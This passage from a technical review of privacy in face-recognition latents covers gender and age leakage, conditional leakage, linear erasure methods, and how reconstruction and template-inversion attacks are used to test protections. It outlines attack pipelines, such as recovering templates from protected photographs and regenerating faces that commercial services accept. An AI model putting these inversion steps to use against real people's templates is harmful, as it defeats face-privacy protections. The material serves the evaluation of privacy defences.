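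Öztürk and colleagues found that PE-MIU came close to hiding gender when they cut each template into 128 blocks instead of the original eight. In one of their attacks, they used PE-MIU's comparison to compare each template with an average template for each group, but they did not compare it with the templates of many individual strangers. The matching attack might therefore reveal more than the 52.1% they measured.

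PFRNet's templates reveal gender even without the matching attack. When the attacker had CelebA photographs and the targets were Adience templates, a support vector machine predicted gender with 86.0% accuracy, while the matching attack reached at most 72.9%. Bortolato and colleagues, who designed PFRNet, had reported near-chance results. According to Öztürk and colleagues, those earlier tests used logistic regression, which can detect gender only if it is encoded linearly.

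PFRNet also left identity information in the attribute code it discards. On CelebA, Bortolato and colleagues found that this 16-number code could be used to tell people apart with an equal error rate of 24%, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal. A code that recorded only gender would have an equal error rate of about 33%, so the attribute code must also hold other information about the person.

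Encrypting the templates would block the matching attack, because an attacker without the private key could not read the similarity scores. Returning only "match" or "no match" instead of the scores may not be enough. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the most similar stranger in the attacker's collection passed as a match for more than 99% of the target templates in every test. Lowering the rate to 1 in 100,000 reduced this share to 0.01% in one test but only to 61% in another.

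### Restoring attributes in altered photographs

Some privacy methods alter the photograph instead of the latent. Bortolato and colleagues describe a common approach, which adds a barely noticeable disturbance that makes a chosen gender classifier fail. People can still see the gender cues, so the cues remain for an attacker to recover.

Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *PrivacyProber*, developed a general procedure for restoring hidden attributes and tested it against several methods of hiding them, using three face datasets. It recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information from every method, although some resisted much better than others. This is only indirect evidence about latents, since an encoder can discard information that an altered photograph keeps. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2024), Rot pointed out that changing every gender cue in a face can remove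 all identity information from the picture.

### What near-chance leakage costs in recognition

The broadest measurements of this trade-off come from Öztürk and colleagues' comparison of TEMPER with earlier methods. The table shows each method's best true match rate on IJB-C, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, with gender leakage kept below a limit. Without protection, the true match rate is 97.6% and the leakage is 96.0%.

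| Method | Leakage up to 52.5% | Up to 55% | Up to 60% | Up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

When its leakage is near chance, TEMPER wrongly rejects 17.6% of same-person pairs, about seven times as many as the unprotected system. FaRM, the best earlier method at that level of leakage, rejects 23.3%. At a stricter false match rate of 1 in 10,000, TEMPER's true match rate falls to 71.0%, compared with 96.3% for the unprotected system.

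TEMPER's true match rate falls by about 3 points when the leakage limit is lowered from 70% to 55%, and by almost 10 more when it is lowered to 52.5%. The size of the second drop depends on the exact limit. Another TEMPER setting had a true match rate of 88.2% and a leakage that also rounds to 52.5%, but it must have been just over the limit, since it would otherwise have replaced the 82.4% in the table.

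Öztürk and colleagues used the test results to pick each method's best settings. This slightly favours TEMPER because, for gender, they had 35 TEMPER settings to choose from, compared with 15 for FaRM and five for PE-MIU. TEMPER's lead at the limits up to 60% remained statistically significant when they resampled the people in the test set, but resampling does not correct for the number of settings.

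The measured loss in recognition performance also depends on the test. On LFW, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, TEMPER near chance was 97.2% accurate, compared with 99.8% without protection, so it made 14 times as many errors. The loss was much larger on RFW than on IJB-C. On RFW, the TEMPER setting chosen for the 60% limit had a true match rate of 75.4%, compared with 96.8% without protection, and the corresponding FaRM setting had a rate of only 19.5%. The RFW figures are noisier because only 12 pairs of different people determine the threshold. Part of the difference between the two tests is probably because RFW compares single photographs, whereas IJB-C templates can combine several.

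PE-MIU, by contrast, loses accuracy because it matches up the blocks of two shuffled templates as closely as possible, which makes strangers look more alike. The average similarity between strangers rose from 0.003 without protection to 0.865 with blocks of four numbers, the only block size that brought gender leakage near chance.

### Shortening templates without labels

The earlier comparison with 42 principal components showed that much of the reduction in leakage requires no information about gender. The table gives Öztürk and colleagues' results from keeping different numbers of leading components.

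| Numbers kept | True match rate | Gender leakage | Ethnicity leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 97.6% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| 128 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| 62 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% | 48.5% |
| 22 | 82.3% | 58.4% | 35.1% |

Keeping randomly chosen coordinates worked almost as well. With the same number of coordinates, leakage differed by at most 5 points and the true match rate by at most 6. The number of coordinates therefore mattered more than which ones were kept, as long as labels weren't used to choose them.

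Several methods that use attribute labels did no better than shortening the latent without labels, though they should have. Among settings with gender leakage between 54.6% and 91.0%, shortening was at least as good on both leakage and recognition as every setting of the Deep Variational Privacy Funnel, Multi-IVE and PASS, and all but three settings of IVE.

Multi-IVE used labels to choose 384 of the 512 components to delete, which left gender leakage at 75.2% and the true match rate at 90.2%. Keeping the 128 leading components instead gave 93.4% leakage, so choosing components by label did help at a fixed length. But keeping only the 42 leading components gave both lower leakage and better recognition than Multi-IVE.

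Labels make more difference when leakage is close to chance. To reduce gender leakage to 52.5% without them, Öztürk and colleagues had to shorten the templates so much that the true match rate was at most 5.1%. For ethnicity, shortening alone gave a true match rate of 37.3% at near-chance leakage, which was better than every earlier method. TEMPER's true match rate was 79.6%, but its leakage was near chance only for probes trained on VGGFace2.

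TEMPER depends heavily on short templates. Shortening the template to 22 numbers accounts for more than 80% of its reduction in leakage, and training against the adversary accounts for the rest. With 256 numbers, gender leakage stayed at 95.5% or higher no matter how heavily Öztürk and colleagues weighted privacy.

### Templates that have all become alike

The easiest way to reduce leakage to chance is to give everybody nearly the same template. Öztürk and colleagues call this representation collapse, and they detect it by comparing the average similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two averages differ by 0.741 in unprotected templates. Both were 0.995 in the version of the Deep Variational Privacy Funnel that follows its public code, at the heaviest privacy weight. Gender leakage was near chance, but the true match rate was below 0.1%. PFRNet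 collapsed in the same way at its strongest setting.

Partial collapse is easier to overlook. At a lower weight, the same version of the Deep Variational Privacy Funnel had a true match rate of 8.2%, and its average scores still differed by 0.055. Reporting only the near-chance gender leakage would make this setting look successful. By contrast, TEMPER's average scores differed by 0.743 at one of its near-chance settings, about as much as without protection.

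Very similar templates can still contain the attribute, as the tightly squeezed ones in the previous section did. If every woman's template is (100, 1) and every man's is (100, −1), the similarity between a woman and a man is 0.9998, but subtracting the shared 100 reveals everyone's gender. Failing to recognise people from their templates is therefore no evidence that the attribute has been removed.

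Preventing templates from becoming alike can improve both recognition and privacy. Öztürk and colleagues trained a simplified version of TEMPER with and without the term that preserves the similarity between photographs of one person. Adding the term raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% and lowered gender leakage from 53.6% to 52.4%.

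## Leakage that appears once another attribute is known

Suppose W and C are the results of flipping two fair coins, and the latent Z is their "exclusive or" (xor), which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

| W | C | Z = W xor C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of C. Z is therefore blind to C, and no classifier that receives only Z can predict C better than chance. But anyone who knows both Z and W can work out C with certainty. For example, if W is 1 and Z is 0, the coins match, so C must be 1.

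For a face, C could be gender and W could be whether the person is smiling. Attackers often know something else about the people in a database, such as hair colour from a public profile. Encoder B from the first section works like the coins, with its first number as W and its second as Z.

He and colleagues use the term conditional leakage for what the latent reveals about C among people who share the same W. There is none if

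P(Z = z | C = c, W = w) is the same for every c, whatever z and w.

### Guessing the attribute from the other label

An attacker who knows W can sometimes guess C without any latent. In CelebA, heavy makeup is more common among people labelled "young" than among the rest, who are called "older" below. Let β be the difference between the two groups' rates of W. The best AUROC an attacker can get from W alone is then

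1/2 + |β|/2.

For heavy makeup and youth, β is 0.285. Suppose 45% of young people and 16.5% of older people wear heavy makeup, and each young person is paired with a random older person. Only the young person wears it in 37.6% of pairs, and only the older person in 9.1%. The other 53.4% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.376 + 0.267, or about 0.64. The strongest association He and colleagues tested, between smiling and high cheekbones, has a β of 0.684 and an AUROC ceiling of 0.84.

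This kind of guessing is called imputation. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) found that it explained most of the success of several known attacks that seemed to extract private attributes from models trained on tabular data. Guessing from the other attributes, without the model, worked about as well as the attacks or better.

Balancing a dataset removes imputation but not necessarily other leakage. Wang and colleagues predicted gender from the correct object labels of photographs with 67.7% accuracy, where chance was 50%. After they removed photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and women, accuracy fell to 53.2%. But they could still predict gender with 63.2% accuracy from the outputs of a recognition model trained on the balanced photographs. They suspect the model had learned from things nobody had labelled, such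 as children in pictures of cooking.

### Why a score below the ceiling proves little

If a latent has no conditional leakage, it can reveal C only by revealing W, so no attacker can exceed the ceiling. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but one at or below the ceiling doesn't rule such leakage out. In the coin example, β is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5. An attacker without W scores exactly 0.5, even though Z and W together reveal C completely.

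Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained an encoder on CelebA to recognise smiling while hiding gender. The best guess of gender from the smiling label alone was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for their neural network attacker. They concluded that the latent revealed no more about gender than the smile prediction did.

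That conclusion doesn't follow, and the comparison was too easy to pass. About 58% of CelebA images show women, so the attacker did worse than it would have by always answering "woman". An encoder with no privacy mechanism also passed, with an attacker accuracy of 56.9%. When Eid and colleagues switched off all the privacy terms in their own method, the attacker's accuracy stayed at 55.3%.

He et al. found a clearer failure in chest X-rays, where W was a collapsed lung and C was a chest tube, a sign that the patient has been treated. The two are strongly associated (β is about 0.77), so the ceiling was 0.886. After LEACE, which equalises group means, an attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, which is below the ceiling. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

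### Measuring conditional leakage

That last figure is a conditional AUROC. For makeup and youth, it is the probability that the attacker's score is higher for a random young person than for a random older person in the same makeup group. The tester computes an ordinary AUROC within each group and averages the two, weighting each by its number of young–older pairs. If there is no conditional leakage, the result is 0.5 whatever score the attacker uses, up to sampling error.

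The attacker is allowed to use W to score the two groups differently, and sometimes must do so to detect the leakage. In the coin example, C equals Z when W is 0 and 1 − Z when W is 1. Logistic regression with Z and W as inputs has to give Z the same weight in both groups. If it ranks people perfectly in one group, it ranks them exactly backwards in the other, and the average AUROC is 0.5. A neural network can learn to reverse the rule between groups, and training a separate probe for each group also works. The tester should also report each group's AUROC, because an average near 0.5 can hide a group in which the attack works.

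Each group also needs enough people with and without the attribute. He and colleagues planned to test 100 pairs of CelebA attributes but dropped 15 because some test sets had fewer than 100 images of one of the four combinations of the two attributes.

### Why one latent cannot hide age linearly in both senses

A designer might hope to hide age overall and also within each makeup group. He and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even for linear classifiers, if age and makeup are associated and the latent keeps a linear signal for makeup. The argument needs only averages:

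1. Take a weighted sum of the latent's numbers that averages 1 for people with heavy makeup and 0 for people without it. This is the linear signal for makeup.
2. To hide age linearly within each makeup group, these averages must be the same for young and older people.
3. Since 45% of young people and 16.5% of older people wear heavy makeup, the sum then averages 0.45 for the young and 0.165 for the old.
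4. To hide age linearly overall, the two averages in step 3 must be equal. But they differ by 0.285, which is β times the gap between 1 and 0.

The only ways to avoid this are to lose the linear signal for makeup or to let the averages within the makeup groups differ by age. Subtracting 0.285 from every young person's score, as in the table, is one way to do the second.

| People | Score that hides age within groups | Score that hides age overall |
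|---|---|---|
| Young, heavy makeup | 1 | 0.715 |
| Older, heavy makeup | 1 | 1 |
| Young, no heavy makeup | 0 | −0.285 |
| Older, no heavy makeup | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all young people | 0.45 | 0.165 |
| Average of all older people | 0.165 | 0.165 |

In the last column, the overall averages match, but anyone who knows whether a person wears makeup can use the score to tell young from old. The score has also become worse at detecting makeup in most comparisons between a young person and an older one. The gap between a young person with makeup and an older person without it has shrunk from 1 to 0.715. The gap between an older person with makeup and a young person without it has grown to 1.285, but such pairs are rarer.

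The same conflict arises for nonlinear classifiers. If a latent is completely blind to C but still holds some information about an associated W, it must have conditional leakage. In the gender-blind ranking encoder from the previous section, for example, rank 3 stood for a face width of 130 mm among women and 139 mm among men, so someone who knows that a face has rank 3 and whether it is wider than 132 mm can tell the person's gender.

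### What LEACE left in CelebA

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage for the 85 remaining attribute pairs in the experiment with four image networks described earlier. They divided 8,142 people into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They fitted LEACE on different people from those used to train the attackers. The attackers received the erased latent and the true value of W. The study used either logistic regression or a neural network as the attacker, depending on which did better on separate validation images.

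| Image network | Conditional AUROC after LEACE | Conditional leakage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

LEACE removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage in every network, as measured by how far the AUROC was above 0.5 before and after erasure (last column).

The scores are high mainly because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces, which an ordinary test with a strong probe also reveals. Most of this leakage is therefore not of the hidden kind in the coin example. Attackers without W, tested on all the images together, scored about 0.003 higher on average than those with W.

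Knowing W made more difference to linear attackers. With W, logistic regression scored 0.579 on CLIP latents of new people, and 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations. Without W, it averaged at most 0.554 on any network. A tester who used only linear probes and ignored W would have underestimated the leakage most for the strongly associated pairs.

### Erasing the attribute within each group

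He and colleagues address this with TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which equalises the means within each group of W instead of overall. For makeup and age, it finds one direction that separates young from older people among those with heavy makeup, and another among those without it. It then removes both directions while changing the latents as little as possible.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both attributes, but the fitted operator applies the same formula to every latent and does not need W. Eid and colleagues fitted a separate eraser for each value of the smiling label, so their system must predict whether a new face is smiling before choosing an eraser.

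On the data used to fit TC-LEACE, no linear classifier can beat a constant answer within either group. Across both groups together, a linear classifier can still predict age to the extent that makeup predicts it, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep that association. An ordinary test can therefore rank the methods wrongly. On the chest X-rays, an attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, although the conditional AUROCs were almost equal (0.767 and 0.771). TC-LEACE also lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE.

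The benefit was smaller on CelebA. LEACE made linear classifiers worse at recognising W, mostly when they compared people who differed in C. TC-LEACE reduced this part of the loss by about two thirds for the most strongly associated third of pairs. It slightly increased it for the least associated third, probably because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

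TC-LEACE gave little extra privacy, since its conditional AUROC on CelebA was only 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's. Like LEACE, it does not constrain nonlinear attackers, and its guarantee against linear attackers holds only on the data used to fit it. Protection for new people is especially weak if one group is small. Among the X-rays without a collapsed lung, He and colleagues had only about 100 examples with a tube to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

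The guarantee also covers only the chosen W. Even if age is hidden among people with the same makeup, someone who knows a person's hair colour may still be able to infer that person's age.

In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove nonlinear conditional leakage while training a face autoencoder, so that its latent would be independent of skin type among people of the same sex. Two networks learn to detect when a person's latent has been swapped with that of someone of the same sex, but only one is told the skin type. If knowing the skin type improves detection, the latent must depend on skin type within a sex, and the encoder learns to remove that advantage.

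On 1,270 photographs, the method reduced a measure of dependence between the latent and skin type from 0.326 to 0.076, where 0 means independence. This measure covers both sexes together, so it doesn't directly show how much conditional leakage remained. The method also made the decoded faces blurry and unrealistic, because the encoder moved facial features into a second code that the decoder receives. Hwa and colleagues then constrained only part of the latent and let the rest record skin type. This helps with editing, but the latent as a whole is not blind to skin type.

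### Which kind of independence to aim for

The right target depends on what the recipient knows or is allowed to learn. Suppose a thief steals a database of latents and knows nothing else about the people in it. If the latents reveal who wears heavy makeup, the thief can use that to guess who is young. The latents then leak information about age even if they reveal nothing more about it once makeup is known, so the designer should aim for overall independence in this case.

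If the recipient already knows who wears makeup, or has permission to find out, hiding what makeup implies about age is pointless. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this unavoidable part the fundamental leakage of a task. The designer can only limit what the latent adds, by making it independent of age given makeup. By the incompatibility result, the latent cannot also be independent of age overall unless it is blind to makeup too.

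In face recognition, the permitted label is the person's identity. All templates with the same identity come from one person and share a gender label, so even an unprotected template satisfies conditional independence from gender. A designer who wants to hide gender from people who don't know whose template it is needs overall independence instead. Age varies between photographs of one person, so a template can still leak it once identity is known.

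The two targets affect the fairness of decisions differently. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that decisions based only on a latent that is independent of group overall must select people from every group at the same rate. If the latent is conditionally independent instead, the error rates must be equal across groups. They tested both targets on Dutch census data, after increasing the difference between the groups' true outcome rates.

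| Target | AUROC on the task | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 30 points | 5 points |
| Overall independence | 0.71 | 1 point | 31 points |
| Conditional independence | 0.89 | 27 points | 3 points |

Overall independence makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. For a classifier that detects heavy makeup from an age-blind latent, the error rates for young and older people must add up to at least β, which is 28.5%. Parikh and colleagues conclude that designers should generally avoid overall independence when the true rates differ. But in their chest X-ray tests, aiming for overall independence lowered AUROC by only about a point and roughly halved the gap in error rates, although probes showed that neither overall nor conditional independence had been fully reached. Conditional independence can hide real differences within a group, such as how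 ill patients with the same diagnosis are.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the choice also depends on whether W causes the input or the input causes W. They consider a predictor whose output would stay the same if C had been different. If W helps to cause the input, the output must be independent of C within each group of W. Smiling is probably like this, since a smile changes the photograph. If the input causes W, as when annotators look at a photograph and label it "attractive", the output must be independent of C overall, provided that the way people entered the dataset did not create the association between W and C. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the output to stay the same when C changes.

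For the person in the photograph, the distinction between imputation and conditional leakage may not matter. An employer who rejects a woman because her makeup suggests that she is young harms her equally whether or not the latent contributed to that guess. Stadler and colleagues give the example of a service that predicts attractiveness. Its users might not expect the prediction to reveal their gender, but the two labels are correlated in the study's face dataset. The researchers suggest that providers test which sensitive attributes a permitted label reveals and tell users the result.

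Their experiments also show why protecting one attribute may not be enough. They trained networks to each predict one of 12 facial attributes, and in each network they suppressed whichever other attribute leaked most beyond what the permitted label revealed. Leakage of that attribute fell, but leakage of another rose. They prove that if no photograph makes the permitted label certain, any latent useful for predicting that label must also reveal something else.

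## Checking the latent by reconstructing the face

A probe predicts only the attribute the tester chose beforehand. A decoder redraws the whole face, so people can notice things that nobody had labelled. A decoder that receives only the latent has no other source of information about the photograph, so if its reconstructions reveal people's gender, the latents do too. If the reconstructions don't reveal gender, the latents still might, because the decoder may not have used information that a probe could use.

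Testers can change the attribute setting a decoder receives (a swap test), train a new decoder that never receives the attribute (an omission test), or use a decoder to reconstruct faces from a recognition system's stored templates (an inversion test).

### Swapping the attribute

The decoder in Fader Networks receives a latent and an attribute setting. A swap test encodes a photograph, changes the setting and checks whether the decoded face changes with it. Lample and colleagues ran this test with human raters on the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, using three CelebA attributes that an earlier editing network, IcGAN, could also change. Ten workers judged each set of 100 pictures. In one task they named the attribute value they saw, and the correct answer for a swapped picture was the new value. In another they judged whether the picture was a real photograph.

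| Pictures | Correct value: mouth open | Smile | Glasses | Judged real: mouth open | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 89.0% | 88.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| Fader Networks, not swapped | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| Fader Networks, swapped | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% | 79.0% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
| IcGAN, swapped | 10.1% | 9.9% | 47.5% | 11.4% | 22.9% | 9.6% |

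Fader Networks' swaps worked far better than IcGAN's, which usually left the mouth and the smile as they were. Lample and colleagues concluded from their example pictures that the latent is invariant to the attributes. The pictures don't show this, because a swap can work well even if the latent still contains information about the attributes.

Suppose one number in the latent records whether the person is smiling. During training, this number always matches the setting, so a decoder that draws the mouth from the setting and ignores the number has the same reconstruction error as one that uses the number and ignores the setting. If training produces the decoder that uses the setting, every swap will succeed, but a probe could still read the original expression from the latent every time.

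A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the latent may still contain a trace of the old value or the decoder may just be bad at drawing the new one. To tell these apart, the tester can decode everybody's latent with the same setting, such as "mouth closed". If the latent were blind to the mouth's position, bad drawing would affect all the pictures equally. If pictures made from open-mouthed photographs still differ from the others, the latent contains information about whether the mouth was open.

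The ratings allow a rough version of this comparison. If the latent were blind, swapped and unswapped pictures should get the same scores, because the decoder would receive the same mix of latents and settings for both. But workers saw the correct mouth in 91.8% of judgments on unswapped pictures and 66.2% on swapped ones. This 25.6-point gap implies that, if every face were decoded with the same setting, the workers' judgments would match the original state of the mouth about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For glasses, the figure is about 59%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap, even if all ten workers always agreed about each picture.

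The smile swaps scored 97.1%, but workers took only 31.4% of them for real photographs, compared with 75.2% of the unswapped pictures. If both sets had similar proportions of smiles, the latents must have contained something that conflicted with the new smile setting. It may have been information about the cheekbones, since CelebA's labels for smiling and high cheekbones are strongly associated.

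These results don't make Fader Networks a bad editor. Lample and colleagues chose their model partly by how well its swaps worked, which makes sense for editing but doesn't select for low leakage. The ratings didn't cover gender or age, and the paper shows example pictures for those instead.

### Leaving the attribute out

An omission test prevents the decoder from hiding traces of an attribute that remain in the latent. The tester freezes the encoder, trains a new decoder that receives only the latents, and uses it to reconstruct the faces of people who were not in the decoder's training data. A classifier then predicts each person's attribute from the reconstructed face. If its balanced accuracy is clearly above chance, the latent still contains information about the attribute.

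The check needs a new decoder, trained without a gender setting, because training then rewards it for using any trace of gender in the latent that helps it reconstruct the photograph. The old decoder has learned to rely on the setting, so it may still not use the trace even when the setting is neutral, halfway between "man" and "woman".

Even so, a leak may not be visible in the reconstructed faces. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of all the faces that fit the latent. Suppose a patch of chin has a brightness of 0.4 in men, because of stubble, and 0.6 in women, and men and women are equally common. If the latent is blind to gender, the best decoder outputs 0.5. If the latent makes it 60% likely that the person is a woman, the decoder outputs 0.52. Both chins look androgynous, and a classifier trained on real photographs may treat them alike.

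A classifier trained on reconstructed faces could learn that 0.52 is evidence for "woman", but it would in effect be a probe that decodes the latent first. The best possible probe on the latent would do at least as well, because the reconstruction can't contain more information about the person than the latent does. The advantages of reconstruction are that people can inspect the result and that training the decoder requires no attribute labels.

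Poor training can also make reconstruction fail. MinusFace and PartialFace alter a photograph on the user's device so that the server can recognise the person without seeing the face. Their designers reported that a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, could not restore the faces. *FaceLinkGen* repeated the attack on both systems using MinusFace's original U-Net design and got almost uniform pictures. Face++, a commercial face-comparison service, accepted at most 0.8% of them as the right person. After the researchers added normalisation layers and changed the training algorithm, Face++ accepted at least 99.8% of the reconstructions.

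### Inverting stored templates

A recognition network has no decoder, but an attacker can use a ready-made face generator. Arc2Face, for example, generates realistic faces from ArcFace templates, using random noise to fill in details that the template does not specify, such as the pose.

If the stolen templates come from a different network, the attacker can first convert them into the kind the generator takes as input. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, did this with only a three-layer network. They generated five faces from each template and tested them on four other recognition systems, at thresholds that let through 1% of impostors. An average of 68% to 84% of the faces passed as the right person, depending on the network that produced the templates. Without the conversion, only 5% to 8% passed.

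*FaceLinkGen* shows that an attacker may not even need an ordinary template. Besides MinusFace and PartialFace, it attacks DecoyFace, which replaces the information useful for reconstruction with another person's face. (The researchers had to rebuild DecoyFace themselves because its code is not public.) The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker runs photographs of 30,000 people through the protection system.
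2. A copy of an ArcFace network learns to produce, from each protected version, the template that the original network gives for the unprotected photograph.
3. For a new person, the attacker passes the recovered template to Arc2Face, which draws the face.

For 2,000 people outside the training data, Face++ accepted most of the regenerated faces, and a similar Amazon service accepted between 74.9% and 99.6% of them, depending on the system. The table also shows how well the attacker could predict attributes, with the error for age given in years.

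| Input | Faces accepted by Face++ | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy (seven groups) | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 92.52% | 64.97% | 5.28 |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 93.49% | 68.64% | 4.92 |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 89.39% | 62.20% | 5.66 |
| Unprotected photographs | – | 94.29% | 71.28% | 4.40 |

To get the attribute figures, the researchers attached a small probe to the copied network, trained the result on FairFace and applied it directly to the protected inputs rather than to the regenerated faces. They say the attributes are also visible in those faces.

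The acceptance rates come from comparing each drawing with the photograph it was made from. When the comparison used a different photograph of the same person, Amazon accepted 78.4% of the drawings for MinusFace, 89.0% for PartialFace and 41.9% for DecoyFace. It accepted 92.6% when the inputs were unprotected.

These systems aim to hide what a face looks like, not to make templates blind to gender, so the figures don't test the blind encoders described earlier. But DecoyFace shows how a reconstruction can mislead. Even the improved U-Net reconstructed the decoy instead of the real person, and Face++ accepted only 1.4% of its images. A tester who saw only those images might have concluded that the person's attributes were gone, although a probe could predict gender with 89% accuracy.

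*FaceLinkGen* also attacks four methods that alter photographs so that friends can recognise the person but machines can't. When either the query or the stored photographs were protected, the attack ranked the right person first in 48.4% to 89.6% of searches. The researchers did not test these methods for gender, race or age, because the methods are designed to keep a person's appearance.

### What other inversion studies measured about demographics

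Other inversion studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measured whether the reconstructed face is recognized as the right person, rather than whether it has the right gender or age.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a demographic test in *DiffMI*. Their attack adjusts the random input of a fixed generator until the generated face has nearly the same template as the target. They worried that the attack would work less well for some groups because the generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that is unbalanced by race and age. The table shows how often recognition networks matched the generated faces to other photographs of the target.

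| People from LFW | Match rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.72% |
| 20 from racial minorities | 93.62% |
| 20 older people | 96.62% |

The attack therefore worked about equally well for these groups, though 20 people is a small sample. The match rates don't show whether the drawn faces had the right race or age. In a separate study, ten participants picked the right person out of three for about 81% of the drawn faces, where chance is 33%.

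A reconstructed face can pass as the right person and still look wrong. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier inversion method sometimes changed a person's apparent gender. The paper's own method predicts descriptions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template and uses them to guide the reconstruction. The paper measures how closely those features match the original face, but not how often the apparent gender matches.

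Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LBFTI*, likewise show that reconstructions by earlier methods can fool recognition systems while visibly differing from the original face. To correct this, they penalize their generator during training when a classifier predicts different values of CelebA's 40 attributes for the reconstructed and original faces. This could make an inversion test more sensitive, because the generator learns to use any trace of those attributes in the latent. But the results would need to be judged with a different classifier, since the generator may have learned to exploit quirks of the first.

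### Separating the latent from the generator's habits

A generator has to give every face some apparent gender and age, even if the latent contains no information about either. *FaceTI*, a GAN-based method that Han and colleagues used for comparison, began to generate much the same face for different people when half the numbers in each template were missing. The generator was presumably defaulting to a typical face.

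*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) examines reconstructed MasterFaces, which are artificial faces that a recognition system matches to many different people. The reconstructions looked like white men, but they matched people from diverse demographic groups. The paper suggests they looked this way because the inversion method builds each face from a set of reference faces, and the resulting mixtures tend to resemble white men.

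Habits like this can make a test look successful. If a generator draws a man 80% of the time, whatever the latent, and 80% of the test people are men, its drawings will have the right gender 68% of the time by chance. The tester can detect this by reporting how often the generator draws a man for the men and for the women separately.

| Generator | Men drawn as men | Women drawn as men | Balanced accuracy |
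|---|---|---|---|
| Habit only | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Habit and a small leak | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Large leak | 95% | 10% | 92.5% |
| Always draws men | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows why a habit can also hide a leak. This generator would score 50% even if every latent fully revealed gender.

Another control is to shuffle the latents, so that the generator reconstructs each face from someone else's latent, and then score the reconstructions again. The habit-only generator would still be 68% accurate, so the tester should count only accuracy above that level as evidence of leakage.

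Drawing several faces from each latent also helps. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) trains a generator to draw many images from the same latent, and treats whatever all the images share as encoded in the latent and whatever varies greatly as missing from it. For gender, the tester also has to compare results across people. If the generator draws ten men from every person's latent, the consistency doesn't show that the latent encodes gender. Gender can also vary between draws and still leak, for example if men's latents produce seven men out of ten faces and women's latents produce five.

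Finally, the generator should not be trained on the people in the test. Otherwise it might match the latent to a celebrity in its training data and take the gender from those images rather than from the latent, as a probe trained on the same person could. In the *DiffMI* experiments, Wang and colleagues checked for this overlap and found that 8 of their 100 LFW test people also appeared in CelebA-HQ.

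### Why reconstruction error cannot detect the attribute

In theory, a tester can check the latent without a classifier by training two decoders, one that receives the attribute and one that doesn't. If the latent already contains the attribute, giving the decoder the attribute as well should not improve the reconstruction. In practice, the difference between the two reconstructions is far too small to measure.

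Suppose each decoder assigns probabilities to possible photographs, and its loss is the number of bits, −log₂ P, for the real one. The lowest possible average loss is H(X | Z) without the attribute and H(X | Z, C) with it. The gain from telling the best possible decoder the attribute is therefore

H(X | Z) − H(X | Z, C) = I(X; C | Z) = H(C | Z) − H(C | X, Z) = H(C | Z).

The first step is the definition of conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the photograph X and the attribute C share once the latent is known. This quantity is symmetric in X and C, which gives the second step. The last step assumes that the photograph determines the attribute, so no uncertainty about C remains once X is known.

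If women and men are equally common, the gain ranges from zero bits for a latent that fully reveals gender to one bit for a blind latent. A 256 × 256 colour photograph consists of 196,608 numbers of 8 bits each, or about 1.6 million bits. Even if the decoder could account for 99% of those bits, about 16,000 would remain. A gain of one bit averages about 0.000005 bits per number in the photograph.

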